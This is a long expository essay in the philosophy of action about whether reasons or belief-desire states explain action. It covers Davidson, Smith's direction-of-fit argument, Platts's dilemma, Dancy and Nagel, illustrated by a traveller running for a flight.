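# Whether actions are explained by the agent's reasons or by the agent's mental states

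## Reasons for action and the standard explanation by belief and desire

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them, and what explains their actions. Suppose a traveller runs through an airport because her flight leaves in fifteen minutes. She is right about the time, and she will miss the plane if she walks. Philosophers have proposed three explanations of her running: the fact that the flight is about to leave, her belief that it is, and that belief together with a desire to catch the flight.

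In ordinary talk, people explain actions by reasons and by mental states interchangeably. "Her flight is leaving", "she thinks her flight is leaving" and "she wants to catch her flight" all answer the question of why she is running, and they don't seem to conflict. Philosophers disagree about which answer is basic and which are shorthand for it. Since the 1960s, the standard view has been that a belief and a desire together explain the action. This view is usually called the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume, who in the eighteenth century argued with a long tradition about how far the faculty of reason can guide conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024), discussion over the past sixty years has moved from that faculty to reasons in the plural.

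### Three kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. If a traveller's flight leaves in fifteen minutes, that counts in favour of running, even if the traveller is dozing in a café. Such reasons can conflict, as when a wet floor counts against running. Most philosophers take them to be facts, because they think only what is the case can favour anything.

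A motivating reason is the reason for which an agent acts. It may or may not also be a normative reason, which is a reason that favours the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. If she does it because the tax will reduce child obesity, her reason favours the tax. A corrupt chancellor who introduces the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company also acts for a reason, but not one that favours the tax.

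An explanatory reason is anything that explains why someone acted, including facts the agent never considered. Suppose a broken scanner slowed the queue at security, but the traveller never learns that it broke. The broken scanner helps to explain why she is running now, but it does not favour running, and it is not a consideration she is acting on.

Motivating and explanatory reasons are harder to tell apart when the explanation mentions the agent's mind. In an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, John punches Peter on finding out that Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but the reason he acts on is the betrayal itself, which is a fact about Peter and not about John's knowledge. This description assumes that a motivating reason is a consideration, something the agent takes to be so and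 treats as favouring the action. A philosopher who thinks that motivating reasons are states of mind would describe the case differently.

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher whose book *Practical Reality* (2000) is the main attack on the idea that our reasons are states of mind, warns against reading "normative" and "motivating" as names for two sorts of reason. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he writes that we have one notion of a reason and use it to answer two different questions. In the traveller's case, we can ask whether there is a good reason to run and what her reason for running is. The same consideration, that the flight leaves in fifteen minutes, seems to answer both. The entry adds a third question, about what explains the action, which can have a different answer, as the broken scanner shows.

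Other philosophers have distinguished the two more sharply, holding that normative reasons are facts and motivating reasons are mental states. Dancy's remark removes one motive for this view without refuting it, since a difference between two questions is no evidence that they concern different kinds of thing.

### Davidson's primary reason

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard answer its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He began with the idea that a reason explains an action only if it lets us see what the agent saw in the action. If a traveller runs through an airport, learning that running appealed to her doesn't help until we know what about it appealed to her. Davidson therefore argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes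 that her action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason. The traveller has a pro attitude towards getting to the gate before it closes, and she believes that running will get her there.

The term "pro attitude" is deliberately broad, covering wants and urges as well as moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, social conventions, and public and private goals, so far as these are attitudes towards actions of some kind. A pro attitude does not require a judgement that the action is worth doing. Davidson observed that a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and finally give in to it without ever having thought it a good idea. If James goes to church to please his mother, we know that he has some pro attitude towards pleasing her, but not whether he enjoys it or thinks it his duty.

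Because the term "pro attitude" is so broad, the account is easy to accept, but it is also harder to say what it rules out. Davidson noted that "wanting" can be used as the general word for all pro attitudes. If a sense of duty counts as one, then a philosopher who thinks that moral conviction can move us without any desire may disagree with little in the 1963 paper. Such a philosopher would object to the further claim that there must be a desire behind the conviction in a narrower sense, a state distinct from any belief. Davidson did not need this narrower claim for his own purposes, and later Humeans have had to argue for it.

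A primary reason explains an action under a particular description. Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which can be described in four ways. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but it was not his reason for alerting the prowler, because he had none. More formally, a primary reason for an action A under a description d consists of the agent's pro attitude towards actions with some property and her belief that A, under d, has that property.

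In a later essay, "Agency" (1971), Davidson distinguished actions from other events by arguing that a person is the agent of what she does if it is intentional under some description. He compared three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, someone spills it on purpose. In the second, he empties the cup on purpose but thinks it holds tea. Spilling the coffee is still his action, because the same event is intentional under the description "emptying the cup". In the third, someone else jiggles his hand, so the spill is not his action. By this test, if the traveller wakes a sleeping child as she clatters past, waking the child is her action, although she didn't mean to do it.

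People often explain an action without mentioning any attitude. Davidson held that they can do so because one half of the belief-desire pair usually goes without saying. A sailor who says he eased the jib because he thought it would stop the mainsail from backing need not add that he wanted to stop it. Often a speaker mentions neither half and just states a fact. "You stepped on my toes" can explain why I step on yours. According to Davidson, it does so by indicating an attitude and a belief that the fact would support, and it fails if I never noticed that you had stepped on them. On his account, the traveller's "my flight leaves in fifteen minutes" likewise indicates her primary reason without stating it in full.

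She would not have run if she had not noticed that the flight was leaving. This shows that she must believe the flight is leaving in order to act on that fact, but it does not establish that the belief, or the belief together with a desire, is her reason.

Davidson also held that the primary reason causes the action, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, his paper did the most to overturn a consensus that reasons could not be causes.

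### Constitutive claims about action

Many things help to explain why the traveller is running, including the broken scanner. Most of them could have been different and she would still have been doing something. Philosophers have mainly wanted a type of explanation that Michael Smith (2004), in *Humeanism, Psychologism, and the Normative Story*, calls constitutive, meaning that an event without one is not an action. Smith, who has defended the Humean theory since the 1980s, states it as a constitutive claim: an action is explained by the agent's desire for some outcome and her belief that she can bring it about by doing something she can "just do" (roughly, do without first having to do something else). If a crowd sweeps the traveller down the concourse, her legs may move much as they do when she runs, but the movement is not an action, because the crowd is causing it rather than such a desire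 and belief.

The constitutive claim that a desire and a belief are what make something an action is much stronger than the observation that people generally act on their desires. A generalisation can have exceptions, but one clear case of an action without both a desire and a belief would refute the constitutive claim. Much of the debate is therefore about hard cases, some of them odd. For each case, the Humean has to show either that it involves a desire and a belief after all or that it is not an action.

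In the introduction to *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith finds the standard account attractive because it can unify explanations that look quite different. His example is explanation by ignorance. Suppose the traveller runs down the wrong corridor because she does not know that her gate has changed. Her ignorance explains her choice only if she wanted to reach the gate and believed that this corridor led to it. The explanation by ignorance therefore presupposes one by belief and desire, rather than competing with it.

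Smith ties the Humean theory to what he calls a truism: whenever someone acts, there is a description of what she does under which she does it intentionally or, equivalently, for a reason. Because action is motivated behaviour, these must be motivating reasons, and Smith says "the obvious answer" to what they are is pairs of desires and beliefs. But the truism requires only that there be reasons and does not specify what kind of thing they are.

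Smith recognizes that the word "reason" could mislead here, and he distinguishes reasons that justify an action from the psychological states that explain it teleologically, that is, by the end it was meant to serve. A cat that meows at the door in the morning because she is hungry and wants food has a reason in the explanatory sense. Smith thinks a cat is not sophisticated enough to have justifying reasons. He takes "When we act, we act for reasons" to be a truism only in the explanatory sense.

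### Four positions and two questions

Three other views are relevant here as rivals or relatives of the Humean theory. Pure cognitivism is the view that beliefs alone can move an agent, without any independent desire. The most important of these are evaluative beliefs, such as the belief that something is good, right or worth doing. Psychologism is the view that motivating reasons are mental states of the agent. Some of its defenders instead say that these reasons are facts about those states, so that the traveller's reason is the fact that she believes the flight is leaving, rather than the belief itself. The normative story is Dancy's view that we explain an action by giving the considerations in light of which the agent acted.

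| Position | What explains the traveller's running | Must a desire play a part? | Is her reason a state of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humean theory of motivation | Her desire to catch the flight and her belief that running will get her there in time | Yes | Yes in Smith's version, though a Humean could say no |
| Pure cognitivism | Her beliefs alone, for instance that the flight is leaving and that catching it is worth the effort | No independent desire | Yes, if combined with psychologism |
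| Psychologism in general | Some mental state of hers, whether a belief or a belief with a desire | No commitment | Yes |
| Normative story | That the flight leaves in fifteen minutes | Not as part of the reason | No |

The last two columns cover different questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Even if the Humean is right that nobody runs for a plane without wanting something, the traveller's reason for running might still be that the flight is leaving, with her desire as a condition of her responding to that reason. Dancy grants something close to this. According to Stephen Darwall (2003) in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, Dancy accepts that desire "must of course be a necessary part of whatever complex led to" the action, and denies only that it is what motivated the action. For Dancy, desire is the state of being motivated, so it is not something further that motivates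 the agent.

Suppose instead that the Humean is wrong, and that the traveller's belief that she ought to catch the flight can move her without an independent desire. Her belief might still be her reason, in which case psychologism would be true even though the Humean theory is false. Dancy rejects both theories. According to Smith, Dancy thinks that if psychological states must figure in the explanation, they should be beliefs rather than desire-belief pairs, but that they typically need not figure in it at all.

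Smith and Dancy disagree partly about terminology. Darwall points out that Dancy uses "motivating reason" for the fact, or supposed fact, in the light of which the agent acted, whereas Smith uses it for the desire and belief that a teleological explanation requires. A Humean could adopt Dancy's usage without giving up any part of the Humean view. Darwall thinks that some of the dispute would still remain. Smith treats desiring something as much the same as having it for a goal, and behaviour can have a goal, in a broad sense, even if the agent takes nothing as a reason. If taking something as a reason is what turns behaviour into action, then a desire and a means-end belief may not be enough for the traveller to be running for a reason, even if both are always present.

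Three of the challenges to the standard account that Smith lists bear directly on the table. Mark Platts argues that evaluative beliefs can sometimes explain actions without a desire. Michael Stocker argues that some explanations of action are not teleological. If he is right, a desire for an end and a belief about how to reach it do not explain every action. Dancy's challenge concerns the reason itself.

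Opinion on that last question seems to have moved. Both versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describe psychologism as the dominant view until roughly 2000, but the earlier version calls it "still very popular today" and the August 2024 revision calls it "now a minority view". This is the entry's own assessment, not a survey result. It also concerns only what motivating reasons are, so a philosopher can reject psychologism and still hold that nobody ever acts without a desire.

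## Desire: Platts's dilemma and Smith's answer from direction of fit

On the Humean theory, nobody acts without a desire. Mark Platts attacked that claim in a few sentences of *Ways of Meaning* (1979), a book mostly about the philosophy of language. To see his point, suppose the traveller is flying to visit a dying uncle. She dislikes him, dreads the visit, and would be relieved if the airline cancelled her flight. But she thinks she ought to go, so she runs.

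Platts observed that moral life contains many intentional actions like this one, which we apparently have no desire to perform. He thought it better to say that we perform them because we think them desirable. He thought much of moral life is difficult because thinking something desirable and desiring it appear to be "distinct and independent". The traveller would struggle less if she always wanted to go when she judged that she ought to.

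A Humean can insist that the traveller does desire to go, since she goes. Platts replied that this is "either phenomenologically false" or "utterly vacuous". It is false if a desire is something that shows up in experience, because the traveller may examine her state of mind and find only reluctance. It is vacuous if the Humean does not say what the desire consists in and gives no ground for attributing it to her except that she acted. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a doctoral thesis from Durham University, reads "desirable" in Platts's passage as covering whatever an agent believes to be good, right or obligatory. The traveller therefore counts as thinking the visit desirable, although nothing about it attracts her.

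The dilemma concerns only whether a desire must be present, so someone who uses it can still hold that reasons are states of mind. Smith (1989) describes Platts and John McDowell as holding that cognitive states alone can make up a motivating reason, a view that combines pure cognitivism with psychologism. In a later paper, *The Object of Desire*, Platts discusses a doctrine that Davidson traced to Aquinas, that whoever acts intentionally acts in the light of some imagined good. If the doctrine is right, some favourable thought accompanies every intentional action, and a Humean has to explain what a desire adds to that thought.

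Humeans often answer with an example, such as Nick Zangwill's of someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin. He keeps off it because he doesn't want to get wet and cold, but if he liked being wet and cold he would leap onto it. His belief about the ice would be the same either way, so something else must explain the difference in behaviour. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* objects that one can't generalise from such examples to all actions. Such examples also leave open what else explains the difference. It could be an evaluative belief, since a person who keeps off the ice may think that getting wet and cold is bad, and a person who leaps may think it is good.

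### What "desire" might mean

Whether the traveller desires to visit her uncle depends on what "desire" means. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* distinguishes seven conceptions of desire, four of which matter most here.

| Conception | What it takes to desire something | Does the traveller desire to visit her uncle? |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | Feeling drawn to it | No |
| Ordinary | Wanting it, as people use the word in conversation | She would say that she doesn't |
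| Broad | Being in any state that moves one towards it | Yes, by definition |
| Dispositional | Being disposed to bring it about, given suitable beliefs about how | Yes, if she has the dispositions |

Platts seems to have considered only felt desire and the broad sense. The American philosopher G. F. Schueler has since restated the problem with the ordinary sense in place of felt desire. He imagines someone who attends a meeting out of a sense of duty, knowing it will be boring. She has no desire to go in the ordinary sense (Schueler calls this a "proper desire"), but in the broad sense she must want to go, because she goes of her own free will. The Humean theory looks false if "desire" has its ordinary sense and true by definition if it has the broad one.

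Matthew Ratcliffe makes a similar complaint about the idea that people always act on their strongest desire. The idea is false if "desire" is used in a restricted sense, because commitments can override desires. If "strongest desire" just means whichever state led to the action, the idea is true but explains nothing.

### Desires that nobody feels

Smith replied to the objection that the posited desire does not match experience by arguing that desires need not be felt. In one of his cases, John has a desire without knowing it. He buys his newspaper at a stand with mirrors and would sincerely deny that he likes to look at himself while he buys it, but when the owner removes the mirrors, he no longer prefers that stand. In another case, John believes that he wants a career in music, but he loses all interest when his mother, who is fanatical about his becoming a great musician, dies. Smith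 concludes that John thought he had a desire which he lacked. A father's desire that his children do well raises a different difficulty for the view that desires must be felt, because he still has it during the hours when he does not feel it.

Smith adds that a desire, unlike a sensation, has a content that a clause can state, such as *that my children do well*. Someone who models desires on sensations therefore has trouble explaining how a desire can be for one thing rather than another.

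The musician is the weakest case. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* points out that John did want a musical career, as a means of pleasing his mother, and that his mistake was to think he wanted it for its own sake. The newspaper stand case is enough for Smith's purpose, because if anyone can have a desire without feeling it, Platts cannot infer from the traveller's reluctance that she has no desire to go.

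It does not follow that the traveller has an unfelt desire to do her duty. We accept that John wants to see himself in the mirrors because his preference disappears when the mirrors are gone. We could run the same sort of test on the traveller. Suppose she learns on the way to the gate that her uncle has recovered and she no longer has any duty to visit, so she goes home. We should expect this if she had an unfelt desire to do her duty, but also if her belief that she ought to go had been moving her on its own, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

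### "I don't want to, but I will"

The main evidence that people can act without a desire in the ordinary sense is that they often say they don't want to do what they are about to do. *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead* explains away these remarks by appealing to two features of how people talk.

"I don't want to visit the dentist" can mean that the speaker has no desire to go, but it more often means that she has a desire not to go. "I really don't want to go" reports a strong desire to stay away, since an absence of desire has no strength. She can have that desire and also want to go, for the sake of her teeth. Russ Shafer-Landau imagines a person saying that he didn't want to stand in front of that bullet, but duty called. On this account he is reporting a desire not to be shot, and he may also have had a desire to do his duty.

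The other feature concerns which desires are worth mentioning. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers are expected to be informative, and people have so many weak desires that most are not worth reporting. Someone might even, on reflection, have a slight desire to eat her car for the iron. A speaker who mentions a desire therefore suggests that it is strong or otherwise notable, and a speaker may deny having a desire that is weak and unremarkable. An employee who says she doesn't want to go to work may mean only that work gives her no pleasure. If pressed, she would agree that she wants to go in order to pay the rent.

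With these explanations, a Humean can keep the ordinary meaning of "desire" and still accept most of what people say. The explanations make the remarks poor evidence against the theory, but they don't support the theory itself. The employee can name something further that she wants, but the traveller, pressed in the same way, may say only that she ought to go, which is how Platts originally described her.

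### Smith's argument from goals

The charge of emptiness is harder to answer. If any of Davidson's pro attitudes counts as wanting, the traveller wants to visit her uncle. But as Schueler points out, her pro attitude might be only her belief that she has a duty to go. Simon Blackburn claims that no belief can explain what someone does unless she cares about what the belief concerns. Schueler replies that this begs the question if caring is a proper desire, and that a cognitivist can accept this claim if caring is only a pro attitude.

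Humeans hold that beliefs and desires are distinct, in the sense that a person could have any belief without any given desire, and the other way round. So they can't close the gap by saying that anyone who thinks an act desirable must desire it. Saying that thinking an act desirable is the same as desiring it doesn't help either. Either the thought is not a belief, which would need a substantial argument, or it is both a belief and a desire, in which case the two are not distinct. Smith makes the weaker claim that, in a rational person, judging an act desirable causes a desire. Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger Humean theory, on which reasoning can change a desire only if the premises include another desire.

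Hume's own arguments are of little use here either, because they depend on his view that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything. Present-day Humeans think desires do have contents, such as *that I catch the flight*, so they can't use those arguments.

Smith therefore needed an argument of his own for a view that, as Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, notes, he calls a "dogma". Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, took up the task, and he returned to it in the fourth chapter of *The Moral Problem* (1994). His argument there has three premises:

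1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state with which the world must fit.
3. Being in a state with which the world must fit is desiring.

Having a motivating reason therefore involves desiring. If the traveller is running for a reason, she has a goal, such as reaching her uncle. The world does not yet match that goal, and the way to make them match is to change the world rather than the goal. A state of that kind is a desire, so she has one whatever she feels or says about it.

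The three premises are about the desire. The Humean theory also requires a means-end belief, here that running will help her reach her uncle, because a goal leads to one action rather than another only through a belief about how to achieve it.

*How Moral Knowledge Motivates* denies that an agent always needs such a belief. A skilled typist may have no beliefs about where her fingers go, and a swimmer who learned by imitation may lack the concepts to describe his strokes. There would also be an infinite regress if doing one thing always required a belief about another thing by which to do it. But Smith requires only a belief about something the agent can "just do". The typist can just type, so she needs only the belief that typing will get the letter written. She can believe that without having any beliefs about where her fingers go, and the regress stops at typing.

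### Two directions of fit

The argument now depends on what it means for the world to have to fit a state of mind. Philosophers usually explain this with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The list and the record could contain exactly the same words, but they differ in whether the purchases or the paper should be corrected when the two don't match.

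Beliefs are like the detective's record, and desires are like the shopping list. On the page after his dilemma, Platts writes that beliefs "aim at the true" and should change to fit the world, while desires "aim at realisation" and the world should change to fit them. This wording is not strictly literal, since beliefs have no aims and the world has no obligation to satisfy anyone's desires. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) point out that Platts did not endorse this view of belief and desire.

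Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a difference in how the two states behave. Suppose someone has a perception with the content that a proposition p is false. Roughly, a belief that p tends to go out of existence, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about that p. If the traveller believes that she is on the plane and then sees the concourse around her, she will stop believing it. If she desires to be on the plane, she will go on desiring it and head for the gate.

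This is part of what Smith calls a dispositional conception of desire. Her desire to reach her uncle is a disposition to do various things in various conditions, including running if she believes that running will get her there and taking a train if she believes that the train is quicker. Most of those conditions will never arise, so to say that she has the desire is to say more than that something moved her to run. Smith hopes to avoid emptiness in this way. He can also allow for feelings, because some desires, though not all, include a disposition to feel something in certain conditions.

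Alexander Miller argued that some of Smith's objections to felt desire also apply to the dispositional conception. Miller knows at once, for example, that he wants to finish his book by the weekend, without inferring it from predictions of his own behaviour. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* finds this inconclusive, since people may be able to tell what they are disposed to do by imagining it.

The thesis gives more weight to Miller's doubt that dispositions can fix what a desire is for. A person might quench her thirst in infinitely many ways, but a finite creature seems to have only finitely many dispositions. This difficulty comes from Saul Kripke's work on what fixes the meaning of a word, and it would arise equally for a dispositional account of belief. It therefore does little to help Platts, who needs beliefs with definite contents to motivate action.

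Smith also wants desires and beliefs to distinguish actions from things that merely happen, but the dispositional conception is not enough for that. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* describes someone who believes that tripping on the kerb would make a girl notice him, and who is disposed to do whatever would make her notice. If he trips because she makes him nervous, he does not trip on purpose, even though he has a suitable belief and desire.

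Sigmund Freud reported a more puzzling case of his own. His sister remarked that his inkstand did not match his desk, and he later broke the inkstand with an apparently clumsy movement. He wondered whether he had done so to make her give him a better one. Both cases suggest that a belief and a desire can help produce a movement without making it an intentional action. Neither is evidence against the claim Platts disputed, that every action involves a desire.

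### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

David Sobel and David Copp regard Smith's definition as the best attempt to make the metaphor precise, but they think it fails. Some of their examples are beliefs that contrary appearances do not change. Fred remains sure that it won't rain even as he watches black clouds approach and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would shake him. Neither state meets Smith's test for belief, yet nobody would say that Jim merely wants 2 + 2 to equal 4.

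Other desires disappear too easily to fit Smith's account. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but switches to another team whenever they start losing. While she roots for them she wants them to win, but that desire disappears as soon as she sees that they are not winning. Smith had suggested that a desire might show itself in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery whose prize is the desired outcome. Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a contest, and a win awarded as a lottery prize would not be a win in a contest.

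Since Smith wrote only of what beliefs and desires *tend* to do, he could treat Fred and Sue as exceptions. But in some cases there seems to be no such tendency. On a hot day a dry road often looks as if it has puddles on it. An experienced driver has a perception with the content that the road is wet, but he knows the appearance is misleading, so his belief that the road is dry doesn't waver.

As the driver example shows, a contrary perception dislodges a belief only if the person takes the perception to be accurate, which means believing what it presents. Smith would then be explaining what a belief is by how it responds to other beliefs. Requiring the person to treat the perception as evidence doesn't help, since treating something as evidence against p means having a belief about it. If Smith instead leaves the perception as a mere appearance, his account gives the wrong result for the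 driver.

Sobel and Copp also consider dropping perception from the test and looking at how a state responds to any other state with the opposite content. This would wrongly count some intentions and desires as beliefs. A new desire not to visit Paris may end an intention to visit it, and contentment with never having seen Paris may end the desire to see it.

How much this matters depends on what Smith was trying to do. Lloyd Humberstone read him as offering no analysis of belief, in which case Smith can use the notion of belief to describe how beliefs behave. Sobel and Copp think he did mean to say what belief and desire consist in, but they accept that the two may still differ in their overall functional roles, for instance in inference. A Humean could therefore give up Smith's test and still distinguish belief from desire, but would need another way to show that every state with which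 the world must fit is a desire, as the third premise claims.

One alternative is to say how beliefs and desires ought to behave rather than how they do. Anscombe already hints at this when she talks of mistakes. Shafer-Landau describes a man who keeps believing that his wife is faithful despite excellent evidence that she isn't. His belief may have no tendency to disappear, but he has a reason to give it up. On Zangwill's version, a perceptual experience that p would rationalise a belief that p, while a desire that p would by itself rationalise an intention to bring p about.

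Sobel and Copp answer that Zangwill's account faces the same problem with perception and reverses the order of explanation. They argue that a belief should track the facts because of the kind of state it already is, just as murder is wrong because of the kind of killing it is. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) raises a standard objection to Smith's analysis and a similar one to Humberstone's, then proposes its own normative account.

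### Whether one notion of fit can support the whole argument

*How Moral Knowledge Motivates* argues that Smith cannot use a single notion of fit for both beliefs and desires. On its account, the direction of fit of beliefs makes sense only as a matter of what people have reason to believe, whereas Smith explains the direction of fit of desires by what people are disposed to do. Direction of fit would then be a different relation for each state, rather than a single relation that runs in opposite directions.

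The step from the second premise to the third has a similar difficulty. If "the world must fit" means only that a goal remains unmet until the world matches it, the second premise is hard to deny, because that is what having a goal means. But the third premise then counts any state that sets a goal as a desire. A pure cognitivist who thinks that the traveller's belief in her duty sets her a goal will either reject the third premise or accept it with "desire" in the broad sense.

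If the phrase refers instead to Smith's dispositions, the third premise has more content but still doesn't exclude the cognitivist's view. Consider the traveller's belief that visiting her uncle is right. It tends to disappear if she comes across convincing evidence that visiting him is not right, as a belief would. But when she perceives that she is not yet with him, it may well endure and dispose her to get there, as a desire would. The first test concerns the proposition that visiting him is right and the second the proposition that she visits him, so a single state could pass both. A cognitivist could therefore accept all three of Smith's premises, agree that the traveller has a desire, and say that the desire is her belief that she ought to go.

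A Humean must deny this, since on the Humean theory the belief and the desire are distinct states. To show that they are distinct, Smith has to argue that the traveller could keep her belief while losing the disposition to act on it, as people apparently do when they are depressed or listless. The argument from direction of fit does not prove this further claim. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published in *Mind* the same year as Smith's paper, objected that he had missed the central issue between the two sides and had not settled it in the Humeans' favour.

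The third premise is too broad in another way, because the world also has to fit hopes and wishes, and people might hesitate to say they desire everything they hope or wish for. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the paper, Smith responded by falling back on the term "pro-attitude" for any state that the world must fit. The term is broad enough for the premise, but it is Davidson's, and it brings the theory back towards the broad sense of "desire" and the charge of emptiness.

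Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, raise a different problem, about what the world has to fit. Philosophers commonly assume that someone who wants p has a desire that is satisfied if p is true, however p comes about. Millie wants to drink milk, but she has no desire that drinking spoiled milk would satisfy. The traveller wants to be on the plane, but not if the police carry her aboard in handcuffs. If Grant and Phillips-Brown are right, Smith's "desire that p" is too simple a description of most desires. He could probably repair the second premise with a fuller account of what satisfies them, and this would not affect Platts's dilemma.

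Some critics reject the first premise because they deny that acting for a reason always means trying to bring something about. Smith can reply that a goal need not be a result beyond the action itself, and that doing one's duty can be a goal. This reply makes the premise easier to accept, but it doesn't show that the traveller has an independent desire, since the cognitivist agrees that she is trying to do her duty.

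### Smith's later view

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revisits his 1994 book. He gives up his argument that ideally rational people would all come to desire the same things for their own sake, but that argument was about normative reasons. He keeps the Humean theory of motivation, and he says the desire and the belief explain an action causally as well as teleologically. In 1994 he had said that his argument for the theory did not depend on whether reasons are causes.

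He also thinks a desire requires little. He presumes that the innate drives connecting an animal's perception of its surroundings with its movements are desires and means-end beliefs in their most primitive form. Infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects therefore have them. If a shark has desires, it would be odd if the traveller had no desire to reach her uncle. But sharks presumably have no thoughts about what is good or right, so their behaviour can't show whether such thoughts could do in other creatures what drives do in sharks.

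Smith now gives desire more content than his 1994 definition did. He treats a desire for something for its own sake as made up of dispositions to feel as well as to act, and he holds that coherence requires them to go together, so someone disposed to be pleased when she imagines an outcome should also be disposed to pursue it. The traveller is not pleased when she imagines sitting with her uncle. Smith could say that she wants to do right by her family for its own sake, and that the thought of doing so does please her. This may be true of many people who act from duty. If it is not true of some of them, they lack part of a desire on this richer conception, and Platts's complaint that the desire is false to experience applies to them.

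That complaint has little force against the 1994 definition, because people can have desires that they neither feel nor admit to. The charge of emptiness still applies in a narrower form. Smith has said what a desire is, so Platts could no longer object that the word has no content. But the argument from direction of fit gives no reason to think that the traveller's desire to go is anything more than her belief that she ought to. To show that it is, a Humean needs a case in which someone keeps the belief but loses the desire.

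## Evaluative belief: whether thinking something good can move us by itself

Suppose the traveller's belief that she ought to visit her uncle sets her running. The claim that the belief moves her "by itself" could mean that it produces a desire to visit him, which then works as Humeans think desires work. Or it could mean that she wants to visit him only in the sense in which we say that anyone who sets out to do something wants to do it. We would then ascribe the desire to her because she is moved, so it would not help explain why she is. The most radical claim is that she runs without wanting to visit him in any sense.

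If the belief produces a desire, a desire still motivates her running, and the Humean theory as Smith states it can be true. Smith accepts that this happens in rational people, but Sinhababu's stronger version of the theory does not allow it. Pure cognitivism needs one of the other two claims, because it says that beliefs can be the whole of what moves an agent.

Much of the interest in the question comes from ethics. Skelton (1997), in *Three Accounts of Cognitivist Internalism Undermined*, sets out a problem that Smith made well known, in the form of three plausible statements that cannot all be true:

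1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges an act right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
3. Nobody is motivated without a desire and a means-end belief, which are distinct states.

Philosophers who think that moral judgements express feelings or attitudes reject the first statement. Others reject the second, because they think a moral belief motivates only people who also care about morality. Pure cognitivists reject the third.

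### Motivated desires and ascribed desires

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished motivated desires, which a person has for a reason, from unmotivated desires, such as hunger, that simply come over us. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, gives the example of a motivated desire for a painkiller, which one wants because one believes it will relieve a headache. A sudden urge to touch someone's elbow, by contrast, is unmotivated.

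A Humean can accept that the desire for the painkiller is motivated, since it comes from an older desire to be rid of the headache. Nagel thought that some motivated desires don't come from an older desire. Suppose the traveller packs a coat because she will be cold next week, although she is warm now. We can say that she wants to be comfortable next week. On Nagel's view, she has this desire simply in virtue of being moved to pack by next week's cold, so the fact that she has it leaves open whether it helped to move her.

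This is also a reply to Smith's later argument from goals. Nagel could grant that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and therefore a desire, but still deny that the desire contributes anything.

Nagel can be read in two ways, however. May takes him to hold that a belief can produce a desire, which then helps to produce the action. But some of what Nagel wrote suggests that the desire is merely ascribed to the agent. The two readings differ on whether a state of desiring, in addition to the belief, helps to produce the action.

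In "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), John McDowell argued that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation can explain what she does. If we add that she wanted to do it, we are acknowledging that what she saw moved her. McDowell considered how we try to persuade someone who has treated another person badly. We may tell him that he doesn't understand what it is for someone to be shy and sensitive. If we are right, he lacks a way of seeing the other person, and giving him a new desire would not supply it.

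Platts came closest to the radical claim in *Ways of Meaning*, where he wrote of intentional actions that we apparently have no desire to perform. His later essay "Moral Reality and the End of Desire" (1980) instead concerns the dependence of many desires on the thought that their objects are worth wanting. If the traveller longs to see Venice and then decides that nothing there is worth seeing, she may stop longing to see it. That is close to saying that evaluative beliefs produce, or at least sustain, desires, and a philosopher could accept it while denying that anyone ever acts without a desire.

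Dancy gave pure cognitivism its most developed form in *Moral Reasons* (1993), seven years before *Practical Reality*. On what he called the pure theory, two representations move the traveller, one of how things are, with her uncle dying alone, and one of how they would be if she went. Her desire to go is her state of being moved by these representations, so it can't also be part of what moves her. Dancy contrasted this with a hybrid theory, on which a belief first gives rise to a desire and the two then motivate together. May holds a hybrid theory. Dancy later gave up the idea that motivating reasons are mental states, but the pure theory still shows that a cognitivist can deny that desires help to move agents without denying that agents have them.

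### People who hold the belief and do not move

The most common objection is that someone can hold such a belief without being motivated to act on it. Suppose the traveller's brother also believes that he ought to visit their uncle, but stays at home. If they share the belief and only she goes, something other than the belief must explain the difference. The Humean says that it is a desire, which she has and he lacks. One can construct a case like this for any belief that is supposed to motivate.

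Stocker described many such people in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). Tiredness, illness, despair or a sense of futility can leave someone with little motivation to pursue what is good, even though he thinks it just as good as before. In one case, a politician spent his youth trying to relieve suffering around the world and now concerns himself only with his family and friends. He knows he could still do a great deal for other people, but he no longer wants to. Depressed people may clearly see the good they could do, and seeing it may make their depression worse.

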